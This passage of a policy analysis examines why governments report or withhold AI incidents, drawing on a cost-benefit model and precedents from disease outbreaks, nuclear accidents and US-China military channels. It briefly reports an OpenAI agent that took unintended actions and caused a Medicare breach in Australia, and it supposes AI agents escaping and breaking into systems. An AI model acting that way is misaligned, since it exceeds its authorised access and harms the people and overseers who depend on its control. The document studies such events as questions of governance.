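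Australia's plans would change several of these quantities. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator with power to impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not notify it rapidly of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Those penalties would raise S. The regulator would also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, which might raise p. According to the news aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would reduce what they lose by reporting.

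The planned trigger is also wider than California's. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech television report based on Reuters, it would cover both cyber incidents and AI systems that do not behave as intended. That wording fits the Medicare agent, which OpenAI says took actions the company had not intended.

None of this is law yet. The government plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027 and has not said how many days companies will have to report an incident. Accounts differ on how firm the commitment is. ČT24 describes mandatory reporting as part of the accepted recommendations, while UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's report, says the review asked the government to consider it. OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the June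 breach. The Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

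## Why a government may withhold what it knows

Once a developer has told its government about an incident, officials must decide whether to tell the body. Laws like the one Australia plans would give governments more reports, and the United States may be moving in the same direction. On 9 October 2026, President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. The demand is not law, but if developers comply, the US government will have incident reports that other governments lack and will have to choose which to share.

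### A model of the decision

Suppose a government that reports an incident gains help and goodwill worth B but loses C. If it conceals the incident, it loses nothing unless someone discovers the concealment. Discovery has probability q, and the government then loses P in total, including lost trust, any sanctions and the embarrassment of the incident itself.

Reporting is then worth B − C, and concealing is worth −q × P on average. The government does better to report when B − C is greater than −q × P, which rearranges to:

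q > (C − B) / P

In an invented example where C is 10, B is 2 and P is 20, the threshold is (10 − 2) / 20 = 0.4. A government that puts the chance of discovery at 30 percent expects to lose 8 by reporting and 6 by concealing, so it conceals. If C falls to 5, the threshold drops to (5 − 2) / 20 = 0.15. The same government then expects to lose 3 by reporting and 6 by concealing, so it reports.

| Change | C | B | P | Reports if q is above |
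|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Cost of reporting cut by 5 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Help and goodwill raised by 5 | 10 | 7 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Penalty doubled | 10 | 2 | 40 | 0.20 |

The formula uses only the difference between C and B, so adding five units of help has the same effect as removing five units of cost. With these figures, doubling the penalty has a slightly smaller effect, and a body without coercive power cannot impose a penalty anyway.

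At the extremes, the chance of discovery doesn't affect the decision. If B is larger than C, the government reports even if nobody could find out, and if C − B is larger than P, it conceals even if discovery is certain. For example, a grave incident might have a C of 30, which gives a threshold of 1.4. Because no probability can exceed 1, the government would conceal it.

The model treats each incident as a single transaction, but governments deal with one another for decades. If a state reports honestly, others may give it the benefit of the doubt next time, and if they catch it concealing an incident, they may distrust its later declarations. Repeated dealings therefore usually favour reporting, but they can also discourage it. If other states punish a government for its first report, that government and those that watched will expect a higher C next time.

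It also assumes that a government decides as one person would. Suppose a cybersecurity agency values the foreign help it expects from a report at 2 and the extra work at 1. The agency would report every time. An intelligence service that gets none of the help might put its expected loss at 9, because the report describes a technique it uses itself. If either can block the report, the service will do so, however useful the report would be to the agency.

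Finally, some officials don't know there is a decision to make. Australia's leaders were not weighing B against C while OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach was slowly being passed along to the Prime Minister's office. A government might also prefer not to ask its developers too many questions, because it cannot withhold information it doesn't have.

### What a report can cost

The most immediate drawback of reporting an incident is that it exposes secrets. A notification is useful to other states only if it describes what the AI system did and, often, which weakness it exploited. Attackers can use the same information until engineers repair that weakness. This risk falls once the repair is finished, so it can justify a delay of days or weeks but hardly permanent silence. Other secrets stay valuable for longer. An agent's logs may reveal how its developer monitors it, which a competitor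 would like to know, or which tools a military customer had connected to it.

A government may also fear for its country's technological lead, because an account of what an unreleased model did during an escape gives rivals evidence of what the model can do. Concern about this kind of risk led the US government to temporarily block Anthropic in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* recalls. However, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites the think tank's earlier argument that tighter restrictions will not fully stop valuable technology from spreading, and adds that restricting models just before release does not slow the frontier of development. If that is right, governments overestimate what secrecy gains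 them, but their decision still depends on their own estimate of C.

A government may withhold what it knows about an AI incident to protect the developer, especially if it is a national champion, a company whose exports, jobs and military contracts matter to the whole country. There is no documented case of this, but the diesel emissions scandal offers a comparison. In 2017 a European Parliament inquiry concluded that EU governments had known for more than a decade that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in laboratory tests, and that their authorities had not looked for cheating software. The inquiry showed more clearly that the authorities failed to act than why, and a regulator may fail to look because it lacks staff. Still, American regulators, who had no carmaker of their own to protect in the case, exposed Volkswagen's cheating in 2015.

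Other states may retaliate, as some countries have done with travel bans after reports of disease outbreaks. With AI, they could ban the model or shut its developer out of their markets. They could also mistake an accident for an attack, because a break-in by an escaped agent looks much like espionage to the victim. A prompt report might remove the suspicion, which would add to B, or the victim might read it as an admission, which would add to C. After the Medicare breach, Australia planned penalties for companies and did not punish the United States. This is only weak evidence against retaliation, because the two countries are allies and the US government had not been running the agent.

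A government may also withhold what it knows to avoid blame at home. Australian officials made the Medicare breach public on 23 September (CNA, *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*), only four days after the Prime Minister's office heard of it. Ministers could direct much of the blame abroad because the agent belonged to a foreign company, although the neglected mailbox was the government's own. A government that had approved the model, or had told voters that its developers were safe, would have found it harder to disclose the breach.

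### Monitoring that could help an attacker

Some of the information that would prove a state's honesty would also help an enemy attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit weapons, even though building them often leaves both sides poorer and no safer than if neither had armed. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure each side that the other is complying, but not so much that it threatens the security of the state being watched.

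Access in this example runs from 0 to 100, and the numbers are again invented. If a rival needs access of 60 to be confident, and the monitored state would be in danger above 40, no level of access suits both. If the rival needs only 30, any level from 30 to 40 suits both. A new monitoring method can make an agreement possible by lowering the access a rival needs or raising the access a state can safely allow.

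Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, on great-power competition between the world wars, and on the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all arming worldwide over the past two centuries.

Iraq shows most clearly how inspections can endanger a government. UN inspectors had wide powers to search for banned weapons, and Iraqi officials obstructed them and accused them of spying. There was some truth in the accusation, since American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998, and their targets included the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein. Yet Iraq had resisted inspectors for years when it had few banned weapons left to hide.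 The American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

The Cold War also fits this argument. In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected as espionage President Eisenhower's proposal that the two countries let each other photograph their territory from the air. But in 1972 they agreed to limit missile launchers, which each could count with its own satellites, so neither had to admit the other's inspectors.

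Three large cases cannot show how often this trade-off prevents agreements, because negotiations can fail for several reasons at once. Saddam Hussein, for example, also wanted to keep Iran unsure about his weapons, a motive that had little to do with what inspectors might tell the United States. A government that intends to cheat will also cite security concerns, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is sincere. The safe level of access can also change. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors at its missile sites, which earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

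Notifying the body of an AI incident should expose fewer secrets than verification would. A notification can give the date, the type of failure and the systems affected without explaining how the model works. But the body would want logs to check that the notification is complete, and records of computing use or access to data centres to check that a developer has no undeclared model. A spy on the body's staff could use this material to learn how to steal the model or what the armed forces use it for.

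Vaynman and Tristan Volpe took the argument further in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which compares technologies with both civilian and military uses. They argue that agreements are hardest to reach when inspectors cannot easily distinguish the two uses and the technology is used throughout both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors must then look closely, and in doing so they learn much more than whether a state is complying. Frontier models seem to have both properties. The same model can draft contracts for a law firm and search for flaws in a power station's software, and an inspector would learn little about which it was doing by looking at the building where it runs.

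### Knowing about another state's violation

A government may also learn of an incident abroad. Suppose its intelligence service can read a foreign developer's internal messages and discovers that an AI agent has escaped. If the government tells the body, the developer may work out how it knew and cut off its access. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson named this problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). They argue that states often want to reveal that another state has broken the rules but hold back for fear of exposing their sources and methods.

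In the reporting model, C now includes the loss of the source, and P is close to zero because few states expect one another to volunteer their intelligence. With P so small, whenever C exceeds B the threshold cannot be met and the government stays silent. Threats of punishment would therefore do little to change its decision, but protecting the source would lower C.

Carnegie and Carson argue that states will share more intelligence with an international organisation if its staff can receive it, analyse it and act on it without circulating it widely. To test this, they gathered data on intelligence that states had disclosed to the IAEA and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

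That result is encouraging, but any of several changes in the same period could have contributed to the fall. The Cold War had ended, and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 had given governments a new reason to share what they knew and the agency a new reason to inspect more thoroughly. Secret disclosures are also hard to count, because researchers can find only those that left a trace.

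Carnegie and Carson themselves point to another drawback, which is that the states with the best intelligence gain influence over the organisation. They can choose what to reveal, and other members cannot check it. Early in 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq seeking uranium from Niger. The agency's experts found that the documents were not authentic, and its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council so on 7 March. An AI body would need similar expertise to avoid basing a finding on a forgery that its members had never seen.

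Their earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), argues that news of one serious violation can persuade other states that cheating is common and make them less willing to comply themselves. A government that wants an agreement to survive may therefore keep quiet about a rival's breach. This could apply to a promise to test AI models before release, if each country suspects that the others' developers are skipping the tests.

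The source that a government wants to protect may be a company that cooperates voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing advanced models, often before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They add that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. If Britain passed details of a weakness to an international body against the developer's wishes, AISI might lose access to that developer's next model. That risk would give Britain a reason to withhold information about an American company, even if it had obtained the information openly. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, also finds AISI in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

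### The Geneva talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them at a summit in California. The two governments then published rather different accounts of the talks.

The next day, Adrienne Watson, spokesperson for the US National Security Council, said that the two sides had exchanged views on AI safety and managing its risks, and that the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also described an exchange on risks, but said that China had objected sternly to American restrictions on its AI industry. These include the Biden administration's limits on advanced chip exports, imposed since 2022. China also wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

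The delegations partly reflected the difference. Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs, led the Chinese side. His rank and department suggest that Beijing saw the meeting largely as part of its relations with Washington, though officials from China's science, industry and internet agencies also attended.

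A frank Chinese account of AI failures would have gone to the government that was restricting China's access to chips, and could have helped American officials decide what to restrict next. The United States had a similar worry. In October 2024 Biden's national security adviser presented a National Security Memorandum on AI that made competitors' operations against the American AI industry a top-tier priority for intelligence collection (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). An official who has read the memorandum may well see a Chinese question about an incident as one of those operations.

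The governments announced no second round of the AI talks before Biden left office. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment did not require either side to disclose anything, and neither did the statement on military operations that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting two years later.

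The Geneva meeting is limited evidence about withholding, because it lasted only a day, was not set up to exchange incident reports, and both accounts of it were written for audiences at home as well as abroad. It does show that one government may want to discuss accidents while the other wants to discuss the restrictions it faces. China would have had more reason to be candid if doing so could have won it some relief from the chip controls, but Washington saw those controls as a matter of national security and did not want to trade them.

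### Washington's request to keep models from Britain

One would expect allies to have much less to lose by sharing what they know with each other. In 2024 the British and American AI institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute the following year, has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026). Yet in September 2026 the US government asked American developers to withhold their new models from the British institute.

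Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. It left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the exclusion when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business and trade. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the release that no organisation outside the United States had access. He also wrote that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

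On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relays Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An unnamed senior official said that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners received them. The official said that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

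The reports describe a request and mention no legal order, although people have called it a block. It is also unclear whether the request explains AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1. Mint says Anthropic appears to have complied, while Bloomberg reported that the company gave AISI no explanation. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra, which is compatible with the official's remark about "every" model only if the American review came first and finished before the release. No published account says whether it did.

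The stated reason reflects the temporary risk of exposing a weakness. A model that can find flaws in American networks is more dangerous before the owners have repaired them, and sharing it increases the number of people who might misuse it or lose it. There may have been other reasons. The Financial Times cited British officials who saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. That same week, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" while Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York proposing a single set of global principles. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI. It also reports that the Trump administration had declined to publish its own AI security framework. Without that framework, outsiders cannot check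 whether the request followed a standing policy, as the official claimed.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. In his speech the next day, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said Britain had been working with the US government and the developers "to retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before release. He said AISI was already testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks at the UN and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland.

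Saying "retain" avoided admitting that Britain had lost anything, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan named only one of the models that AISI was testing, and the reported request did not mention the company that makes it. Reuters could get no immediate comment on the reversal from Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic. The press accounts of the reversal mention no written terms or end date, so the public evidence for it is a newspaper report and one minister's statement. The accounts also leave open whether American officials will still test each model first.

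When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. He was still very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, because of the conversations Britain had held. He credited diplomacy and did not mention any repairs to American systems. If he is right, Washington changed course because it valued Britain's goodwill, which is part of B, and C may not have changed. But Narayan had lobbied for the change himself, according to the Telegraph, and had an interest in presenting it as a diplomatic success.

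The dispute was about access to models, and nobody has suggested that Washington hid an incident from Britain. It matters for incident reporting because AISI's tests provide evidence from outside the developer's own government, and that government interrupted them with a request to two companies. An international body would probably find it harder than Britain did to get such a request withdrawn. Britain is a close ally with what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government agency for regularly testing powerful models, so it could offer Washington useful work in return. A new body would have less to offer, and if China joined, American officials would have to assume that Chinese officials might see whatever they shared.

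## How states have notified disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and military incidents

Governments were obliged to notify one another promptly of dangerous events long before anyone proposed an AI body. The fullest record concerns disease. In 1951 the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, issued rules requiring states to report certain outbreaks within 24 hours, but it had no power to enforce them. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, WHO hoped that persuasion would be enough, but some states kept quiet because they feared losing trade and travel. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, for example, its neighbours banned Peruvian food. Peru lost about $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in illness and lost work.

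### SARS in 2003

China traced its first case of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) to 16 November 2002. Eleven days later, an early-warning system that scans online news alerted WHO to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China. WHO asked for information, but the Chinese government dismissed the request, according to *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025), a working paper on why states report outbreaks.

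Phone and internet messages from Guangdong province, where the outbreak began, kept news of it circulating. The Transparency Policy Project credits these messages, along with private services such as ProMED-mail, which collects outbreak news from health workers and the media, with prompting WHO's second formal request on 10 February 2003. The next day, 87 days after the first case, Beijing reported 300 cases and 5 deaths, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*. The government said the outbreak was under control and refused WHO's request to investigate on site. Later that month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infected other travellers. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* (Tsai, Tseng and colleagues, 2013) puts the worldwide toll at 8,422 cases and 916 deaths.

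China had not broken any duty to notify, because by then the rules covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO had no authority to publish what it knew without the consent of the state concerned, but it issued a global alert on 12 March. The epidemic led governments to finish a revision of the rules begun in 1995.

### The steps in the revised Regulations

WHO's members adopted the revised International Health Regulations in 2005, which took effect on 15 June 2007. The regulations cover any event that might become an international health emergency, whatever its cause. Officials assess whether an event has a serious impact, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If it meets at least two of these four criteria, the state must notify WHO. States must always report cases of a few diseases, including SARS and smallpox.

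The table gives the time limits. The 48-hour limit for assessment comes from *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, and the others come from WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assess an event | The state where it happens | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO | The same state | 24 hours after the assessment |
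| Answer a WHO request for verification | The same state | 24 hours |
| Report signs of a risk in another country, such as an imported case | Any state | 24 hours, as far as practicable |
| Agree whether there is an international emergency | WHO's Director-General and the state | 48 hours, after which the Director-General can proceed without agreement |

A national authority that hears of an event at noon on Monday can therefore notify WHO as late as noon on Thursday and meet the deadline. Any earlier days when a hospital or mayor withheld the information do not count. In the 2026 study *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a field epidemiologist recalls a municipality that did not want to officially declare a cholera outbreak because it was a tourist destination.

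WHO may use reports from other sources, such as journalists or doctors, without waiting for a state to notify it, but before acting on them it must consult the state concerned and try to get them verified. If the state declines WHO's offer to help assess the risk, WHO can share what it knows with other states when the danger is great enough. Sources get little protection, because WHO may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified".

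A state that notifies WHO promptly gets some confidentiality in return. WHO generally does not share the notification with other states until, for example, it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread.

The last step is for WHO's Director-General to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting the affected state and a committee of outside experts. The state can argue against a declaration but cannot veto it. WHO then issues non-binding recommendations, for example on travel.

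Most notifications attract little attention. By December 2011, WHO had posted on a secure website 24 events that the United States had reported, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half involved influenza, and the others included botulism, contaminated heparin and an oil spill.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

WHO learned of the Covid-19 outbreak from public sources rather than from a notification by the Chinese government. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the website of the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission, according to Channels TV's *Ten key moments in WHO's Covid-19 response* (2021). WHO's epidemic intelligence service also saw a report on ProMED-mail. WHO dates the first alerts to 30 December.

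WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January and received details on 3 January, slightly after the 24-hour limit. The larger problem was that China left out the virus's genome, which other countries needed to develop tests. Chinese laboratories had sequenced it by the first days of January, but it became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai released it without waiting for official permission. WHO said on 21 January that there was evidence of the virus passing between people.

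WHO was also slow to declare an emergency. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree, and the Director-General did not declare one until 30 January. An independent panel reviewing the response pointed to the month between the alarm in Wuhan and the declaration, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*. The panel's later report, covered in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, contrasted the speed of digital information with the "slow and deliberate pace" of the Regulations, which require confidentiality and verification at each step. Verification protects states from false alarms, but it also lets the state with the most to lose influence how fast WHO can act.

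WHO advised against travel restrictions when it declared COVID-19 an emergency, but 174 countries, territories and areas had imposed them by 23 March 2020, according to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*. Worsnop, Grépin and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* that WHO's information contributes to such restrictions, because an alert that helps states prepare also gives them a reason to close their borders. Governments that expect border closures have less reason to report outbreaks.

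### South Africa and the Omicron variant

In November 2021 scientists in South Africa found a variant of the COVID-19 virus with unusually many mutations. The earliest known sample dated from 9 November. South Africa told WHO on 24 November and the public on 25 November, and WHO named the variant Omicron the next day. By then Britain had suspended flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States were announcing restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry likened the bans to punishing the country for its advanced genome sequencing.

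The variant was already present outside the countries that the bans targeted. Dutch health authorities later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa notified WHO. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when Omicron was already spreading fast in both countries.

South Africa reported the Omicron variant although it could expect heavy losses and little help. It probably had little to gain by waiting, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had placed sequences of the variant in a public database by 23 November 2021, and the news would have come out within days. South African scientists also routinely shared their data openly. Nobody has shown whether the travel bans made other governments slower to report afterwards.

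### Did the 2005 revision speed up reporting?

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) measured delays in discovering and reporting 347 outbreaks. Half of the outbreaks took 20 days or more to discover. The median time from an outbreak's start to public communication was 32 days, and WHO published its own report after a median of 49 days.

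They then compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the revised Regulations took effect. Discovery became much faster, with an undiscovered outbreak about 84 percent more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. The speed of public communication did not change significantly. That difference matters because discovery depends largely on laboratories and trained staff, while an announcement also depends on whether officials want to make it. However, the average number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public fell from 2.4 a year to 0.75.

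Even the gain in discovery may have had little to do with the Regulations. When Kluberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with other cut-off years, they found the largest improvement around 2005, two years before the new rules applied. By then, governments had experienced SARS and internet reporting was spreading. The study also covers only outbreaks that WHO published, so it misses any that a state successfully hid.

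Tsai and colleagues compared 322 WHO reports on avian and H1N1 influenza, from 2003 to mid-2009, with ProMED-mail's reports of the same events. ProMED-mail's came four days earlier on average. They credit the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations with narrowing the gap, but it narrowed most in 2003 and 2004, before states had adopted the revision. In their regression, the odds of a gap longer than three days also rose each year, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting improvement. The gap is also a poor measure of honesty, since it was longest in the freest countries, probably because journalists there report outbreaks before officials do.

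Ge looked instead at which states changed their behaviour. She argues that a country with close ties to the major powers gets help when it reports an outbreak, because closing the border would hurt both sides. An isolated country mostly gets border restrictions, so it prefers to stay silent unless WHO is likely to publish the news anyway. Her data cover 151 countries from 1996 to 2019, and she measures isolation by how far a country's votes in the UN General Assembly differ from those of the United States. From 2005 onwards, countries isolated from the United States appeared in more WHO outbreak notices. Countries isolated from China or Russia showed no such change.

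Ge's study is the best evidence that a body without coercive power can change a state's decision by publishing independent information. However, the estimated effect is more than four times as large in her fullest statistical model as in her simplest. WHO's new freedom to publish could also have raised the number of notices without any state becoming more candid, but the result held when Ge removed notices that showed no sign of government cooperation.

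Catherine Worsnop, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, tested whether states report outbreaks late because they cannot detect them or because they do not want to reveal them. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), which uses data on how quickly outbreaks were reported from 1996 to 2014, she finds evidence that both unwillingness and inability cause delays. She concludes that policy must not only improve detection but also reduce the harmful economic and political consequences of reporting, such as the trade and travel barriers that other states put up.

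Meningitis in Africa shows how reporting can change when its consequences for a state change. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford. Governments may have feared that reporting cases would bring closer checks on their citizens. Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, found that in the following years the share of 54 African countries reporting any cases fell by about 5 percentage points a year. In 1996 an international programme began to supply subsidised vaccines to countries that reported an epidemic, and the share began to rise by about 6 points a year. Reports of measles, to which neither policy applied, did not follow this pattern.

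The fall in reporting was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the band of 21 countries with a history of large outbreaks, because countries outside it could more plausibly claim to have no cases. The study cannot prove that vaccines caused the recovery, partly because WHO standardised meningitis reporting at about the same time. But Laxminarayan and colleagues point out that a better reporting procedure should have helped most inside the belt, and the rise was larger outside it.

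### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states, and a year later for four states that had rejected an earlier set of amendments. States could opt out, and the United States did so in July 2025.

The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each state must also name a national authority to coordinate its compliance. The main changes to reporting replace "may" with "should" in two places, which strengthens the wording but does not create a duty. A state should now consult WHO about events that do not yet require a notification, for instance because it lacks the information to assess them. WHO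 should now share information about a serious risk when the state refuses to collaborate.

The amendments keep the 24-hour limits and the rule that WHO must consult the state before acting on unofficial reports. They do more to increase the benefits of reporting, since WHO must now work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and other products after it declares an emergency. If it succeeds, a country in South Africa's position could expect some help along with the travel bans.

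### Chernobyl and the Early Notification Convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon, so they knew the accident was serious, but they did not tell other countries. On the morning of 28 April, fallout on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. After high readings elsewhere in Sweden, experts used the wind direction to trace the fallout to the Soviet Union.

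Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. The Soviet government then announced the Chernobyl accident in a few sentences on the evening news, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. Sweden had already measured the radiation, so Moscow had little to gain from staying silent any longer.

When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, only voluntary IAEA guidelines covered such accidents. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it took effect on 27 October 1986. A state must notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may physically affect "forthwith". It must give the nature, time and exact location of the accident, then follow up with information such as the likely cause, the material released and the weather. The convention sets no deadline in hours and does not give the IAEA a right to enter the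 site.

A state must report a nuclear accident if radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and the release "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state. The state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it meets this test. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report them voluntarily.

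The convention is easiest to obey when other countries are already watching. Japan could hardly have concealed the emergency at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and it informed the IAEA on 11 March 2011, the day of the earthquake and tsunami that caused the emergency.

### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that occurs in spent nuclear fuel. The amounts detected there were harmless, but no country had reported an accident. Laboratories exchanged readings through an informal European network, the Ring of Five. The IAEA collected measurements from its members and asked whether they knew of any event that could have released the ruthenium, and none reported one.

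French and German experts used weather models to trace the release to the southern Urals region, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak complex. In November Russia's own weather service published readings from a village near Mayak that were almost 1,000 times those of the previous month. Rosatom, the state nuclear company, denied any accident there. A Russian commission suggested that the material might have come from a satellite burning up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA had found no satellite that fitted that explanation.

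In 2019 a large group of European scientists published an analysis of more than 1,000 air measurements. They estimated that about 250 terabecquerels of ruthenium had been released, and concluded from its age and chemistry that it probably came from reprocessing fuel that had left a reactor only about two years earlier. Russia still did not accept responsibility, and an international inquiry organised by a Russian institute ended without agreement on the source.

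It is unclear whether any state broke the convention, and the IAEA never published a finding that named a source. Russia could argue that a release too weak to harm people abroad had no "radiological safety significance" for another state. French experts estimated, however, that a release of this size would have called for protective measures within a few kilometres of the source. The convention does not require states to report an event like this, which was serious at home but harmless abroad.

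### Military channels between the United States and China

In 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which their armed forces meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In 2008 they added a telephone line between their defence ministries. Neither arrangement requires the two countries to report an incident within a set time or to answer a call.

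| Date | Event | What happened to the channels |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collide | Chinese officials do not answer American calls for hours; a special maritime meeting follows in September |
| October 2008 | The US approves arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends military exchanges for several months |
| January 2010 | The US approves further arms sales to Taiwan | China suspends exchanges again; maritime talks resume in October |
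| December 2020 | The two sides dispute the agenda of a maritime meeting | The Chinese delegation does not attend |
| August 2022 | The speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visits Taiwan | China cancels maritime talks, defence policy talks and calls between commanders |
| February 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister declines a call from his American counterpart |
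| April 2024 | The presidents agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts | The maritime working group meets again |

Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used its hotlines with China, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official said that since 2021 China had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior leaders. Both accounts come from American officials, and the United States has also cut contacts, including most military exchanges after the collision in 2001.

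The two governments disagree about what the channels are for. American officials most want them to work when relations are bad. Chinese officials have argued that the surest way to avoid collisions is for American ships and planes to stay away from China's coast, and that a safety channel could make American patrols there look normal. China also suspends the channels in protest, and the protest has more force if the United States values them.

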